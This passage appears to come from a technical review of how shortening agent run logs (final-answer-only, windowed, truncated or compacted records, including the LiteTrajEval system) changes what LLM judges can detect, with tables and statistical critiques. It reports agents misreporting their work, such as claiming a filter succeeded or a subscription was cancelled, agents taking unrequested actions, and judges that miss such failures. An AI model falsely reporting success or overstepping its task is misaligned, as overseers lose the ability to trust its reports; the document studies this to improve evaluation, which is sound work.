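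p = 2 × P(X ≥ 18) ≈ 0.60, where X ~ Binomial(32, ½)

so the gain is not significant. With 32 changes, the split would have to be at least 23 to 9 for p to fall below 0.05.

That doesn't make the two records equally good. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 7.5. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of items a paired test needs:

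N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected and σ² is the variance of the per-run differences (+1 for a fix, −1 for a break, 0 otherwise). The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With δ = 0.02 and σ² = 0.16, about 3,100 runs are needed. Few developers will have that many labelled runs, and a few hundred verdicts are usually too few to support a claim that shortening lowers accuracy by "less than two points". Testing the two records on different runs would require even more runs. In 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that testing both models on the same items typically took less than half as many items as testing them on different ones.

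Some verdicts would change even if the records were not shortened. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, ran each judge three times on the same 100 phone-agent runs, with nothing changed between passes. The three verdicts disagreed on 6 runs with GPT-5-mini (2025) and on 4 with Gemini 3 Flash. On average, that is about 4 and 3 changed verdicts between two passes, so perhaps 5 to 8 of the 32 changes in the example above would be noise. The simplest control is to judge the full records twice and count the verdicts that change. Averaging several verdicts per record also helps, since *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that randomness in a model's answers is typically a larger source of error than the choice of questions.

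Software updates can have a much larger effect. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, reran one judge two months later on a newer version of the program that serves the model, and the judge repeated its earlier decision on only 289 of 400 runs. A developer who judged full records in August and shortened ones in October could easily mistake such a change for an effect of shortening.

McNemar's test also assumes that the runs are independent. If four agents attempted each task, a quirk in one task can change four verdicts at once. To account for this, Wang, Gu and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, each with all its runs.

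### Results from agent judges

The largest study of this kind is *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026). Seven models judged about 2,200 agent runs and pairs of runs, both in full and with part of each run hidden in three ways. The first replaced earlier history with a marker and kept the recent steps, the second merged several operations into one higher-level action, and the third showed only the result of work the agent had delegated. Of the verdicts that were right on the original record, 20.3% were no longer right when the history was missing, 31.0% when operations were merged and 30.9% when delegated work was hidden.

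These figures count only breaks. In the invented example, the same measure would give a loss of 14 out of 160, or 8.8%, even though accuracy rose. The real data also left room for fixes. On AgentProcessBench, for example, Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026) had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each label) of only 64.8% when it judged the original records directly.

The losses also include cases where the judge gave no usable verdict. When evidence was missing, judges that went straight to a verdict mostly got it wrong, while those that first had to assess the evidence abstained more often. An abstention takes some of a developer's time, but a wrong verdict may go unnoticed, so the two should be counted separately.

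Sheshanarayana and Goli recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts by putting the missing material back. They had selected verdicts that were right on the full record, which makes the high recovery rate less impressive. Asking the judge again about the shortened record is a more informative comparison, and it recovered fewer verdicts. Missing evidence therefore explains at least some of the losses that random variation would not.

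Mohammadi's experiment isolates the effect of lost evidence more cleanly. In a simulated customer-support desk, a scripted agent handles each case correctly, and a program then changes one step to create a fault. Each faulty run has a "clean parent", the correct run it came from. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the agent's final reply is the same as in the parent. When a small open-weight judge, told to check each step, saw the steps, it flagged all 200 of these runs and none of their parents. When it saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged faulty and clean runs at nearly the same rate. On the 100 faults that changed the reply, seeing the steps made no measurable difference.

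The correct runs have only about six steps, so there was little to gain from making them easier to read. A test on runs of a hundred steps could come out differently. Mohammadi also showed why the judge's instructions must stay the same. When the judge could see every step but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on the 200 faulty runs and on their parents shrank from 100 points to 69.

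Some evidence suggests that a judge can do better with less of the record. In *StepShield* (2026), a judge watches for agents going rogue in runs of up to 20 steps. Its score for catching them early was 0.52 when it saw only the current step, 0.59 with the five preceding steps and 0.55 with the whole history. *StepShield* attributes the drop from 0.59 to 0.55 to irrelevant early steps diluting the signal. That is plausible, but a difference of 0.04 could also be mostly noise, or the net result of many changes in both directions.

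Wang, Gu and colleagues do count verdict changes in both directions, but they compare two shortened records. They gave a judge at most eight screenshots per run, either evenly spaced or chosen around informative actions. Accuracy was 89.6% with the evenly spaced screenshots and 89.3% with the others, but the verdicts differed on 57 of 931 runs. The evenly spaced screenshots led to the right verdict in 30 of these and the others in 27 (p of about 0.8).

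### Scores that answer other questions

When a person or a model rates a summary's completeness, the rating measures how much of the run the summary covers. A summary that keeps 99% of a log could score well and still leave out the one command that deleted a customer's files. Automatic measures have the same problem. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the mutual information between a document and its summary, given the question to be answered. This is closer to I(T; f(T)) than to I(Y; f(T)), so it counts details that have no bearing on the label. The estimate can still help show which model writes better summaries, and in the paper's experiments information per token did track the quality of later answers.

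He and colleagues also measured the answers directly. On questions about medical records, GPT-4o scored 4 points higher with summaries written by models of 7 to 8 billion parameters than with the full text. Of the summaries that caused errors, 36.3% contained a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer and 30.4% left out necessary details. A judge that relies on a false statement in a summary may do worse than one that lacks the evidence.

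A judge's agreement with people measures how well it judges the record it received. Showing what shortening changed also requires the same judge's score on full records. Agreement also depends on what the people looked at. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), annotators reviewed errors that judges had flagged, and agreed with the best judge about the location of roughly 88% of them. They didn't look for errors that no judge had flagged, so a judge could still score well on this measure if its record hid half the errors. If annotators read the same shortened record as the judge, they may miss the same things.

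Comparing complete judging systems doesn't isolate the effect of shortening, because the systems differ in other ways too. Phan and colleagues compared their system, which compacts the log and makes one call, with AgentRx, which makes several. With GPT-5-mini as the judge in both, their system came within three steps of 83% of the annotated failures in the Magentic-One runs it flagged, against 45% for AgentRx. This is a good reason to consider using their system, but the two also differ in their instructions and the hints they give the judge about suspicious steps, and the comparison doesn't include the same judge reading uncompacted logs. In the retail runs, the average log was already shorter than the 50,000-character limit, so the limit can't have forced much cutting there.

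### Testing for rare evidence

In the earlier example of 5 harmful runs in 1,000, shortening could hide the evidence in all five and lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A random sample of 200 runs would contain one harmful run on average, and none 37% of the time. A paired test on that sample could show no difference between the full and shortened records even though the shortened record is useless for detecting harm.

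Long runs can be just as scarce in a test set. Wang, Gu and colleagues allowed 48 screenshots per run, and only 12 of their 931 runs had more. Nearly all the runs were therefore judged on complete sets of screenshots, so the overall accuracy at that limit barely reflects the effect of leaving some out.

A developer needs a separate set of runs in which a known piece of evidence decides the verdict, such as a single dangerous command or a cell that the agent filled in by hand. Injecting faults into good runs is an easy way to build one, but the judge must also score the original, clean runs for comparison. In Mohammadi's first round of tests, the judge that saw only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, even though it could not see the faults. It flagged the clean originals just as often, so subtracting their flag rate from that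 of the faulty runs gives the correct detection rate of zero.

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate extends to 3.6%. At that rate, only 55% of its flags would be right if 5% of real runs were faulty.

Injected faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Mohammadi had a language model drive the agent for 60 episodes, and an automatic checker found 13 faulty ones, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 injected early stops. It makes sense to include real failures in the set where available and report their results separately.

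## What does a judge miss when it sees only part of the run?

The simplest way to shorten a run is to keep parts of it based on their position and drop the rest. A developer might give the judge only the final answer, the final screen, the last few steps, or the beginning and the end. Or they might cut every tool output at a fixed length. Each cut hides different failures. A cut can also make the judge fail a good run by removing the evidence that the agent did the work.

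### Only the final answer

An agent's reply to a customer can read well even when the agent skipped a required check. In Mohammadi's support-desk experiment, the agent is supposed to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund the authorised amount or escalate, and then reply.

The table shows the results by type of fault for Qwen2.5 14B (2024) as the "outcome judge", which saw only the request and the reply, and as the "step judge", which also saw the steps.

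| Planted fault (50 runs each) | Does the reply change? | Flagged by outcome judge | Flagged by step judge |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | no | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | no | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | no | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before finishing | yes | 100% | 96% |
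| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (100 clean runs) | – | 33% | 0% |

The outcome judge tended to flag runs that involved a refund, whether or not the refund was proper, which made it seem fairly good at catching improper ones. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund and 10 of the 16 in which the customer had already received one, but none of the other 50 clean runs.

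Its false alarm rate was 33%, even though the prompt told the judge that not seeing the steps was no evidence of failure and that it should flag a reply only if the reply itself gave a reason. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, about 9% of this judge's flags would be right. The false alarm rate fell to 23% when Mohammadi reran the judge on newer software, so the exact figure isn't stable, and a stronger model might follow the prompt better.

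The step judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, although it could have noticed that nothing in the run supported them. It flagged the promise of a voucher all 8 times, but the other three promises only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, which no observation mentioned. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run. A developer may therefore need to ask the judge to compare the reply with the steps. For example, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) instructs its judge not to count a claim that appears only in the agent's final message.

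### Only the final screen

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recordings of people doing computer tasks. The median recording had 121 steps. People followed pairs of instructions that differ in one requirement, and swapping the two instructions in a pair produces runs that look complete but did the wrong thing.

When Qwen 3.6 27B (2026) saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, it passed 41% of the good runs and 43% of the bad ones, no better than guessing. With the instruction and the list of actions but no screenshots, it passed 82% of the good runs and 66% of the bad ones. When it saw the whole run, its balanced accuracy was 77.6% on the benchmark's harder tasks and 96.0% on the easier ones.

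Most of the tasks involve two applications, so the last screen often can't show all of the work. That may be why the judge marked more than half of the good runs as failures. The test is also unusually hard, because every bad run is a near miss. A final screenshot would probably be better at showing that an agent had crashed or got stuck.

Unrequested actions are especially easy to miss from the final screen. If an agent buys an extra item and then the right one, the last page may confirm only the second purchase. Agents made similar mistakes in two of the AgentHorizon runs. One posted an update to a company-wide Slack channel instead of the intended one, and the other published a changelog nobody asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 (2026), acting as judge, passed both runs even though it could open every screenshot, so a judge may not use the evidence even when it is kept.

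#### All the actions, but one page

Some judges see all of an agent's actions but only its last observation. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) used this design to judge web agents. The benchmark has 1,302 runs by four models on five existing benchmarks, and experts labelled each run for success, side effects and repetition. The judges received every action and the agent's reasoning, plus either the last screenshot or the last page's accessibility tree, a text outline of the page.

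They compared these inputs most fully with GPT-4o mini (2024) as the judge:

| Input besides actions and reasoning | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| Last screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8% |
| Last page as text | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6% |

The three other models that judged both ways also had higher recall with page text than with the screenshot. Precision differed only slightly, and the input that gave higher precision varied by model. Supplying both was no better than supplying either one alone, which Lù and colleagues attribute to distraction.

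Removing the page lowered F1 by only 4 to 5 points, so the judge was evidently relying heavily on the agent's own account, which is risky when that account is wrong. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. Another agent opened an item in the first row of a page, mistaking it for one in the second row, and the judge accepted that too. The screens from those steps could have shown both errors.

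A judge can also make mistakes when it has the evidence it needs. In one run, a user asked an agent to buy cereal, and the agent only put it in the cart. The list of actions was enough to show that the agent had never checked out, but the judge passed the run anyway. No judge in AgentRewardBench reached 70% precision, though the judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may pass fewer failed runs.

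The judges were even worse at noticing side effects. Going by the published percentages, 72 of the 1,106 test runs (6.5%) had one. About 7% of GPT-4o mini's side-effect flags were right, which is roughly what it would have got by flagging runs at random.

### Only the last few steps

*StopLoss* (2026) describes a small model that reads only an agent's last three steps to predict whether the agent is about to fail. The larger judges it is compared with have the same limit. The web benchmark WebVoyager applies a similar limit to screenshots. A short window makes sense for noticing that an agent is stuck, but it hides early mistakes that later steps build on.

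Suppose an agent filters a sales table to the wrong year at step 10 and spends the next 90 steps writing a report. The last steps show a report whose totals agree with one another. A judge needs to see the filter step or the original table to discover that all the totals are wrong.

Other early mistakes stay visible. In a 115-step recording from AgentHorizon, the instruction asks for a triangle in a logo, but the person draws a pentagon, which is still in the finished image near the end. A judge that sees only the last dozen screenshots could catch this mistake but couldn't tell where it began. How much a judge misses by seeing only part of the run therefore depends on whether mistakes leave traces in the part it sees.

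A judge that follows a run as it happens can't see what comes later. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an agent had to heat a mug before putting it in its place. A judge that saw the run only up to each step scored putting the mug down too early at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Its score for opening the microwave rose to 0.66 once it could also see the agent heating the mug, and to 0.76 with the full run. A judge that sees only the beginning can penalize necessary preparation and reward a shortcut.

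### The beginning and the end

Keeping both ends of a transcript preserves the task and the result. The judge in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) evaluates simulated customer-service runs from at most 12,000 characters of transcript. If a transcript is longer, a program replaces the middle with a marker. Every retail run in the collection used by Phan and colleagues exceeds this limit.

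This cut can hide a change that undoes earlier work. An agent might enter the right delivery address, overwrite it with another customer's address halfway through, and end by confirming that it has set the address. The beginning and the end agree, so the judge passes the run. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* mentions this kind of case in its judge's instructions, where the agent overwrites a correct state with wrong data. The cut can also hide a harmful action that the agent later reversed, such as making a private file public for twenty steps.

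The cut is also likely to remove the faulty step in logs like TRAIL's web searches, where that step tends to be near the middle.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* reports that its judge tends to pass failed runs. Cutting out the middle of the run may contribute, but the scoring rule also favours passing. The judge gives two verdicts per run, and the run passes if they differ, as they did in about 2% of runs. Judging the same runs uncut would separate the two effects.

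### A cap on each tool output

A character cap keeps every step but shortens the judge's record of what the agent saw. The customer-service judge gets the first 600 characters of each tool result. StopLoss allows 900 characters per observation and 700 for the agent's reasoning and commands.

Such a cap can lead a judge to accept false claims or reject true ones. Software tests often print a summary of failures at the end of a long output, so a judge that sees only the start may believe the agent's claim that everything passed. If a customer's record lists the relevant order after the first 600 characters, an agent that describes the order correctly will seem to have invented it.

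The judge should at least know that something is missing. The system in *AJ-Bench* (2026) puts a warning in any page text it has cut, and tells the judge to assume nothing about the rest and to use tools to fetch it. A judge without tools can't fetch the missing text, so it also needs the option of saying that it can't decide.

Sometimes tool outputs are cut before the logs reach a judge. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a test of whether a tighter limit on tool outputs changed the performance of coding agents. The logs stored only previews of up to 2,000 characters. None of the nearly 8,000 tool results the researchers inspected was longer than that, so they couldn't tell whether the limit had ever taken effect. A judge given these logs in full would also have been reading cut outputs. Developers should store the original length of every output and record when a cut occurs.

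### Truncated prompts in code evaluation

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, report how judges do when a prompt is too long for them. These aren't agent runs. The judge sees two code completions, chat answers or code edits and predicts which one a developer preferred. Six of the judges had windows of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, so many prompts didn't fit. The table gives the accuracy on truncated prompts minus the accuracy on prompts that fitted, in percentage points:

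| Judge | Window (tokens) | Completions | Chat | Edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Selene 1 Mini | 2,048 | −23.2 | −13.4 | −10.5 |
| Prometheus 2 | 2,048 | −12.3 | −13.1 | −4.5 |
| PairRM | 2,048 | −5.3 | −1.9 | −4.2 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 3,000 | +45.4 | +7.7 | −4.3 |
| Selene 1 | 4,096 | −29.1 | −11.2 | −2.1 |
| Skywork Critic | 4,096 | −17.6 | −1.0 | −8.6 |

Accuracy was lower on truncated prompts in 16 of 18 comparisons. The average loss was 9.8 points for the three judges with the smallest windows and 11.6 for the two with the largest, and a judge with a 4,096-token window had the largest single loss. These figures from the table don't support Mittal and colleagues' statement that judges with larger windows lost less.

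The gain of 45.4 points looks like an artefact. GRM-Gemma-2B was right on all of the truncated completions (about 68, as implied by its overall score). In this part of the data the developer always preferred the second completion, so a model that always picked the second would have perfect accuracy. For example, if truncation removed the completions themselves, the model would be scoring two identical texts, and the program's tie-breaking rule would decide the result.

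The two conditions also use different examples, and the truncated prompts are the long ones, which may be harder to judge even in full. The losses are therefore weak evidence about truncation, and weaker still about agent runs, where the missing part may be a hundred steps rather than some surrounding code.

### When the end is enough

Cutting part of a run does no harm if what remains is enough to determine the verdict. For a verdict of success, the task must be about the end state, the judge must see all of that state, and nothing the agent did along the way could disqualify the run. Many computer tasks nearly meet these conditions. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives editing slides and making plots as examples of tasks a judge can check by comparing the initial and final states.

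In AgentRewardBench, a GPT-4o judge that saw the text of the last page recognized 95% of the successful runs on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in office software. It recognized only 56% on WorkArena++, whose tasks combine several subtasks. The published figures imply that it passed about 6% or 7% of the failed runs in both sets, so the main change on the longer tasks was that it rejected far more successful runs. This could be because the last page can't show every subtask, though the longer tasks are also harder to judge in other ways. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) finds that judging phone agents from the final screen alone is less accurate than using a method that examines each step.

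The end state is less reliable for detecting harm. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared a judge that read the trajectory with one that could inspect the files and data the agent left behind but not the trajectory. Of 127 harmful runs, both judges caught 66, the end-state judge alone caught 33, the trajectory judge alone caught 10, and neither caught 18. The end-state judge did better overall because a trajectory can omit important facts, such as which file a command really changed.

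But eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught came from runs in which the agent obeyed a harmful instruction and left everything as it had found it. In another run, the agent deleted documents, and the end-state judge couldn't tell them from documents that had never existed. A copy of the initial state would have let it notice the deletion, but not the eight harms that left no trace.

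## Can fixed rules shorten a log without losing the evidence?

Fixed rules can remove a lot of text from a log while keeping every step, because tool outputs are long and often repeat. They work less well when the decisive evidence looks like ordinary output, for example when an agent misreads a correct table.

### Masking, repeats, compact formats and selection

Masking replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder but keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, tested it on coding agents, for which tool outputs make up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. When the agent is about to take turn t, the output oᵢ of an earlier turn i becomes

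o′ᵢ = placeholder if i < t − M, and oᵢ if i ≥ t − M

so only the last M outputs remain. With M = 10, a run of 100 equally long turns would shrink to about 24% of its length (16% + 84% × 10/100). A judge would then see what the agent wrote about the first 90 outputs but none of the outputs themselves. That is risky, since the judges in AgentRewardBench often believed an agent's mistaken account of its own work. Masking should still do less damage than replacing the whole earlier history with a marker, as Sheshanarayana and Goli did, because the actions stay.

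Deleting repeated tool outputs can also lose evidence, because an output that repeats earlier text usually contains new text too. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLite*, found that 41.75% of the tool outputs in a set of bug-fixing runs shared text with another output in the same run. Among overlapping pairs, the lines found in both outputs made up a mean of 18.1% and a median of 5.9% of the lines found in either, so a program can seldom delete a whole output as a duplicate. In one run, the agent edited two lines of code and printed the changes. Two steps later it tried to run the tests and printed the same changes again, along with a new configuration error. A program that deleted the second output as a repeat would also delete the error.

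Removing near-duplicates can also lose evidence, because the word that differs may be the one the judge needs. If a customer's order record has 50 different words and one changes from "pending" to "cancelled", the two versions share 49 of 51 distinct words, an overlap of 96%.

Compact formats save space without losing any values. JSON, a common format for structured data, repeats every field name in every record. The order {"order_id":"W1001","status":"pending","total":25} takes 50 characters in JSON but only 16 as a table row under a shared header. A hundred such orders would shrink by about two thirds.

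If an output is still too long, a program can select passages from it. One method, maximal marginal relevance, picks passages one at a time. Each time, it takes the passage u with the highest value of

λ · sim(u, a) − (1 − λ) · max sim(u, v), with the maximum over all v in S

In this formula, a is a description of what matters, S is the set of passages already chosen, sim measures how similar two texts are, and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the program has already chosen one passage. A second passage has a relevance of 0.8 but nearly repeats the first (similarity 0.9), so it scores 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29. A third is less relevant (0.5) but mostly new (similarity 0.1), so it scores 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32, and the program chooses it next.

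### How LiteTrajEval shortens a run

LiteTrajEval, which Phan and colleagues built to fit runs into 50,000 characters, combines the last three of these methods and uses rules to decide which steps keep the most text.

A language model helps write the rules in advance, once for each kind of work. A program collects tool outputs from past runs, replaces details such as web addresses, timestamps and long numbers, and groups nearly identical outputs. The model reads one example from each group and proposes text patterns that indicate a warning or an error. This takes a few model calls, and developers can review the patterns.

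When a new run arrives, no language model is involved until the judge reads the shortened log:

1. A program converts the log into a standard form: the task, the final answer and a list of steps, each with an input and an output.
2. The rules mark each step as a warning or an error if its output matches a pattern. All other steps are "ok".
3. The program groups warnings and errors with related steps nearby and lists these regions as hints for the judge.
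4. It rewrites structured outputs compactly and replaces repeated text with a reference to the earlier copy.
5. If the log is still too long, it shortens outputs until the log fits, starting with the ok steps.

Each output has a minimum length set by its status, lowest for ok and highest for error. The program shortens ok outputs first, then warnings, then errors, moving on only when every output with the current status has reached its minimum. Within a status, it shortens the longest output to the length of the next longest, then shortens both together, and so on.

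Suppose that four outputs have to fit into 12,000 characters and the minimums are 500, 1,500 and 4,000 (all invented numbers):

| Output | Status | Minimum | Original length | After the first cut | Final length |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | ok | 500 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| B | ok | 500 | 9,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| C | warning | 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| D | error | 4,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
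| Total | | 6,500 | 22,000 | 17,000 | 12,000 |

The program first cuts B to the length of A and then shortens both to 1,500. It uses maximal marginal relevance to choose which passages to keep, measuring relevance against the task and the step's input. B loses five sixths of its text, while the warning and the error stay whole. With a budget of 9,000, A and B would drop to 500 each and C to 2,000. If the budget is below 6,500, the minimum lengths no longer fit, so the program truncates the log instead.

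If each ok step keeps at least 500 characters of output, 100 of them would fill the whole 50,000-character budget, even without their inputs. A run of several hundred steps would need a larger budget or smaller minimums.

### Failures without an error message

The order of the cuts makes sense if failures tend to produce warnings and errors. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined the same failed runs that Phan and colleagues later used, 29 from retail customer service and 44 from Magentic-One. In each run, annotators identified the first failure from which the agent never recovered. Failures that typically produce an explicit error or block, such as an invalid tool call, a login wall or a lost connection, made up only about 7% of these in the retail runs and 23% in the Magentic-One runs. The agent had misread a tool's output in 24% of the retail runs and 34% of the Magentic-One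 runs.

To recognize a misreading, the judge needs the part of the tool's output that the agent misread. In one retail run, the agent looked up a product and reported how many T-shirt options were available. To check that number, the judge has to count the available options in the tool's response. If the list has been shortened, the judge can't do this and may conclude that a correct count is wrong.

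Phan and colleagues found that the rules, used without a judge, flagged a possible failure in 25 of the 44 Magentic-One runs (56.8%) and 9 of the 29 retail runs (31.0%). They flagged nothing in the other 39 runs, where presumably every step was marked ok. In those runs, the minimums for warnings and errors would protect nothing, and the program would cut the longest outputs first.

An error that the rules find may not be the one that mattered. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had people mark every mistake in 50 failed runs. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the 331 non-critical mistakes. LiteTrajEval could therefore keep thousands of characters about an error that the agent fixed in the next step, but cut a table that the agent later misread.

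Evidence of some silent failures survives compaction. In one retail run, the agent told a customer that it could cancel just the garden hose in a pending order. The shop's policy doesn't allow partial cancellations, so the agent cancelled the entire order. No tool reported an error, but LiteTrajEval's judge found the mistake. The evidence was in short messages, which are the last to lose text because the program cuts the longest outputs first. The program also keeps each step's input, so a dangerous command would normally remain visible even if its output was shortened.

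The greatest danger is that a fixed rule will cut a decisive line from a very long, normal-looking output. Phan and colleagues have deployed LiteTrajEval on an agent that diagnoses faults on a cloud platform, where a few log queries return most of the text. Shortening the largest outputs accounts for most of the space saved, but it could also remove the clue that the agent overlooked.

The selection step might work better if it also used what the agent wrote next. If the agent wrote "the database was healthy", the program could look for passages about the database. That would help expose false claims, but not facts the agent never mentioned.

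### The comparison with AgentRx

AgentRx, which Phan and colleagues chose as their baseline, uses more computation. It generates checks, such as the T-shirt count, from the tool descriptions, the domain's policy and the run itself. Programs or a language model apply the checks to each step. A judge then reads the run and a list of violations, and names one critical step.

Phan and colleagues ran AgentRx in its cheapest configuration. In this table, "found" is the share of annotated failures within three steps of one the system named, counting only runs in which it named at least one step:

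| System and judge | Magentic-One runs flagged | Magentic-One failures found | Retail runs flagged | Retail failures found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentRx, GPT-5-mini | 97.7% | 45.4% | 86.2% | 59.2% |
| LiteTrajEval, rules only | 56.8% | 47.8% | 31.0% | 54.5% |
| LiteTrajEval, GPT-5-mini | 97.7% | 83.1% | 89.6% | 82.1% |
| LiteTrajEval, Gemini 3 Flash | 95.4% | 77.6% | 86.2% | 77.8% |
| LiteTrajEval, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 73.1% | 82.7% | 77.8% |
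| LiteTrajEval, DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.4% | 67.1% | 72.4% | 73.9% |

Phan and colleagues write that the gain over AgentRx is roughly 20 to 35 percentage points on both sets, but their table gives 14.7 to 22.9 for the retail runs. With GPT-5-mini in both systems, LiteTrajEval's retail result is 23 of 28 failures and AgentRx's is 16 of 27. That difference could still be chance (p of about 0.06, if the failures are treated as independent). The stricter comparison, which allows an error of only one step, probably contains a misprint. It lists AgentRx's result on Magentic-One as 40.2%, or 21 of 77, but 21 of 77 is 27.3%. The count was probably 31. LiteTrajEval is well ahead with either figure, at 66.2%.

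A bigger problem is that the scoring favours systems that name several steps. LiteTrajEval can list any number of steps, and it listed three in the garden hose case. AgentRx is designed to name one. The 43 Magentic-One runs that AgentRx flagged contain 77 annotated failures, so with one step per run it could find at most about 56% of them, unless a step was close to two failures. It found 45.4%, which is not far below that limit. If each match came from a different run, AgentRx named a step close to an annotated failure in 35 of the 43 runs, or 81%.

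This ceiling matters much less for the retail runs, which average barely more than one failure each. But extra guesses still carry no penalty. Three guesses spaced well apart, each with a tolerance of three steps, cover 21 steps, more than half of a typical 36-step retail run.

AgentRx is also not a very strong baseline. When Barke and colleagues tested it with GPT-5, it placed the critical failure within three steps of its actual location in 72.4% of the retail runs, compared with 50.6% for a single call that read the whole run without the list of violations. On Magentic-One, though, AgentRx reached 47.7% and the single call 50.0%. Across seven sets of failed runs, Qi and colleagues found that AgentRx named the exact step 23.1% of the time on average, while seven models that read the full run in one prompt averaged between 20.0% and 31.3%.

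So a single call on the full log might have done as well as LiteTrajEval. Phan and colleagues didn't test this, so their results show that a compacted log can support useful diagnoses, but not whether compaction made the diagnoses better or worse.

Judging all 73 runs with GPT-5-mini cost $2.46 with AgentRx and $0.42 with LiteTrajEval. Based on the averages, AgentRx used about 3.3 million input tokens and LiteTrajEval about 0.7 million. The full logs contain about 1.2 million tokens, assuming four characters per token, so a judge that read each one whole in a single call would have achieved most of the same reduction. Most of the saving therefore comes from making one call instead of several, not from shortening the logs.

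#### An untested budget

The retail runs hardly test compression, since most of their logs probably fit into the budget uncut. Even a typical Magentic-One run may have needed little cutting. The Magentic-One logs average 82,607 characters, but some of that is formatting. Barke and colleagues counted an average of 1,280 characters per step in these runs, or about 42,000 for a run of median length (33 steps). The longest log had to be cut by at least 86%, but the published results don't separate long runs from short ones.

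Phan and colleagues tried only the 50,000-character budget. *StepShield* comes closest to testing different budgets, but it varied the number of steps the judge saw and didn't shorten outputs by rule. A developer who wants to use a system like LiteTrajEval should run the same judge on the same logs at, say, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 characters and without a limit, and look at the silent failures separately.

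### Masking while the agent is still working

There is better evidence on how masking affects agents during a run. Lindenbauer and colleagues gave coding agents 500 bug-fixing tasks and managed their history in three ways. The agents kept everything, masked all but the last ten tool outputs, or had a language model replace older turns with a summary. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task:

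| Agent's model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

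Masking was about as good as summarizing and usually slightly cheaper. It cut costs by half or more compared with the full history in four of the five cases. In the analysis by Lindenbauer and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning solved significantly fewer tasks with masking (down 4 percentage points) and with summaries (down 9), although they conclude that neither method significantly reduces the share of tasks solved.

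The best number of outputs to keep depended on the software running the agent. Ten worked best in SWE-agent, the program used for the main experiments. In OpenHands, a similar program, keeping ten made the agent much worse. Keeping 58 made masking competitive with summaries again. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history and SWE-agent removes some of them, so ten turns in OpenHands contain less useful information.

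These experiments measure agents at work, and a judge may need different parts of the log. An agent that has lost a tool output can often get it back. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) argues that most benchmarks hide the harm from shortening because the agent can reread its own files. It also found that, in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. A judge needs those instructions to recognize a violation, but it can't retrieve them if it reads a shortened log in a single call.

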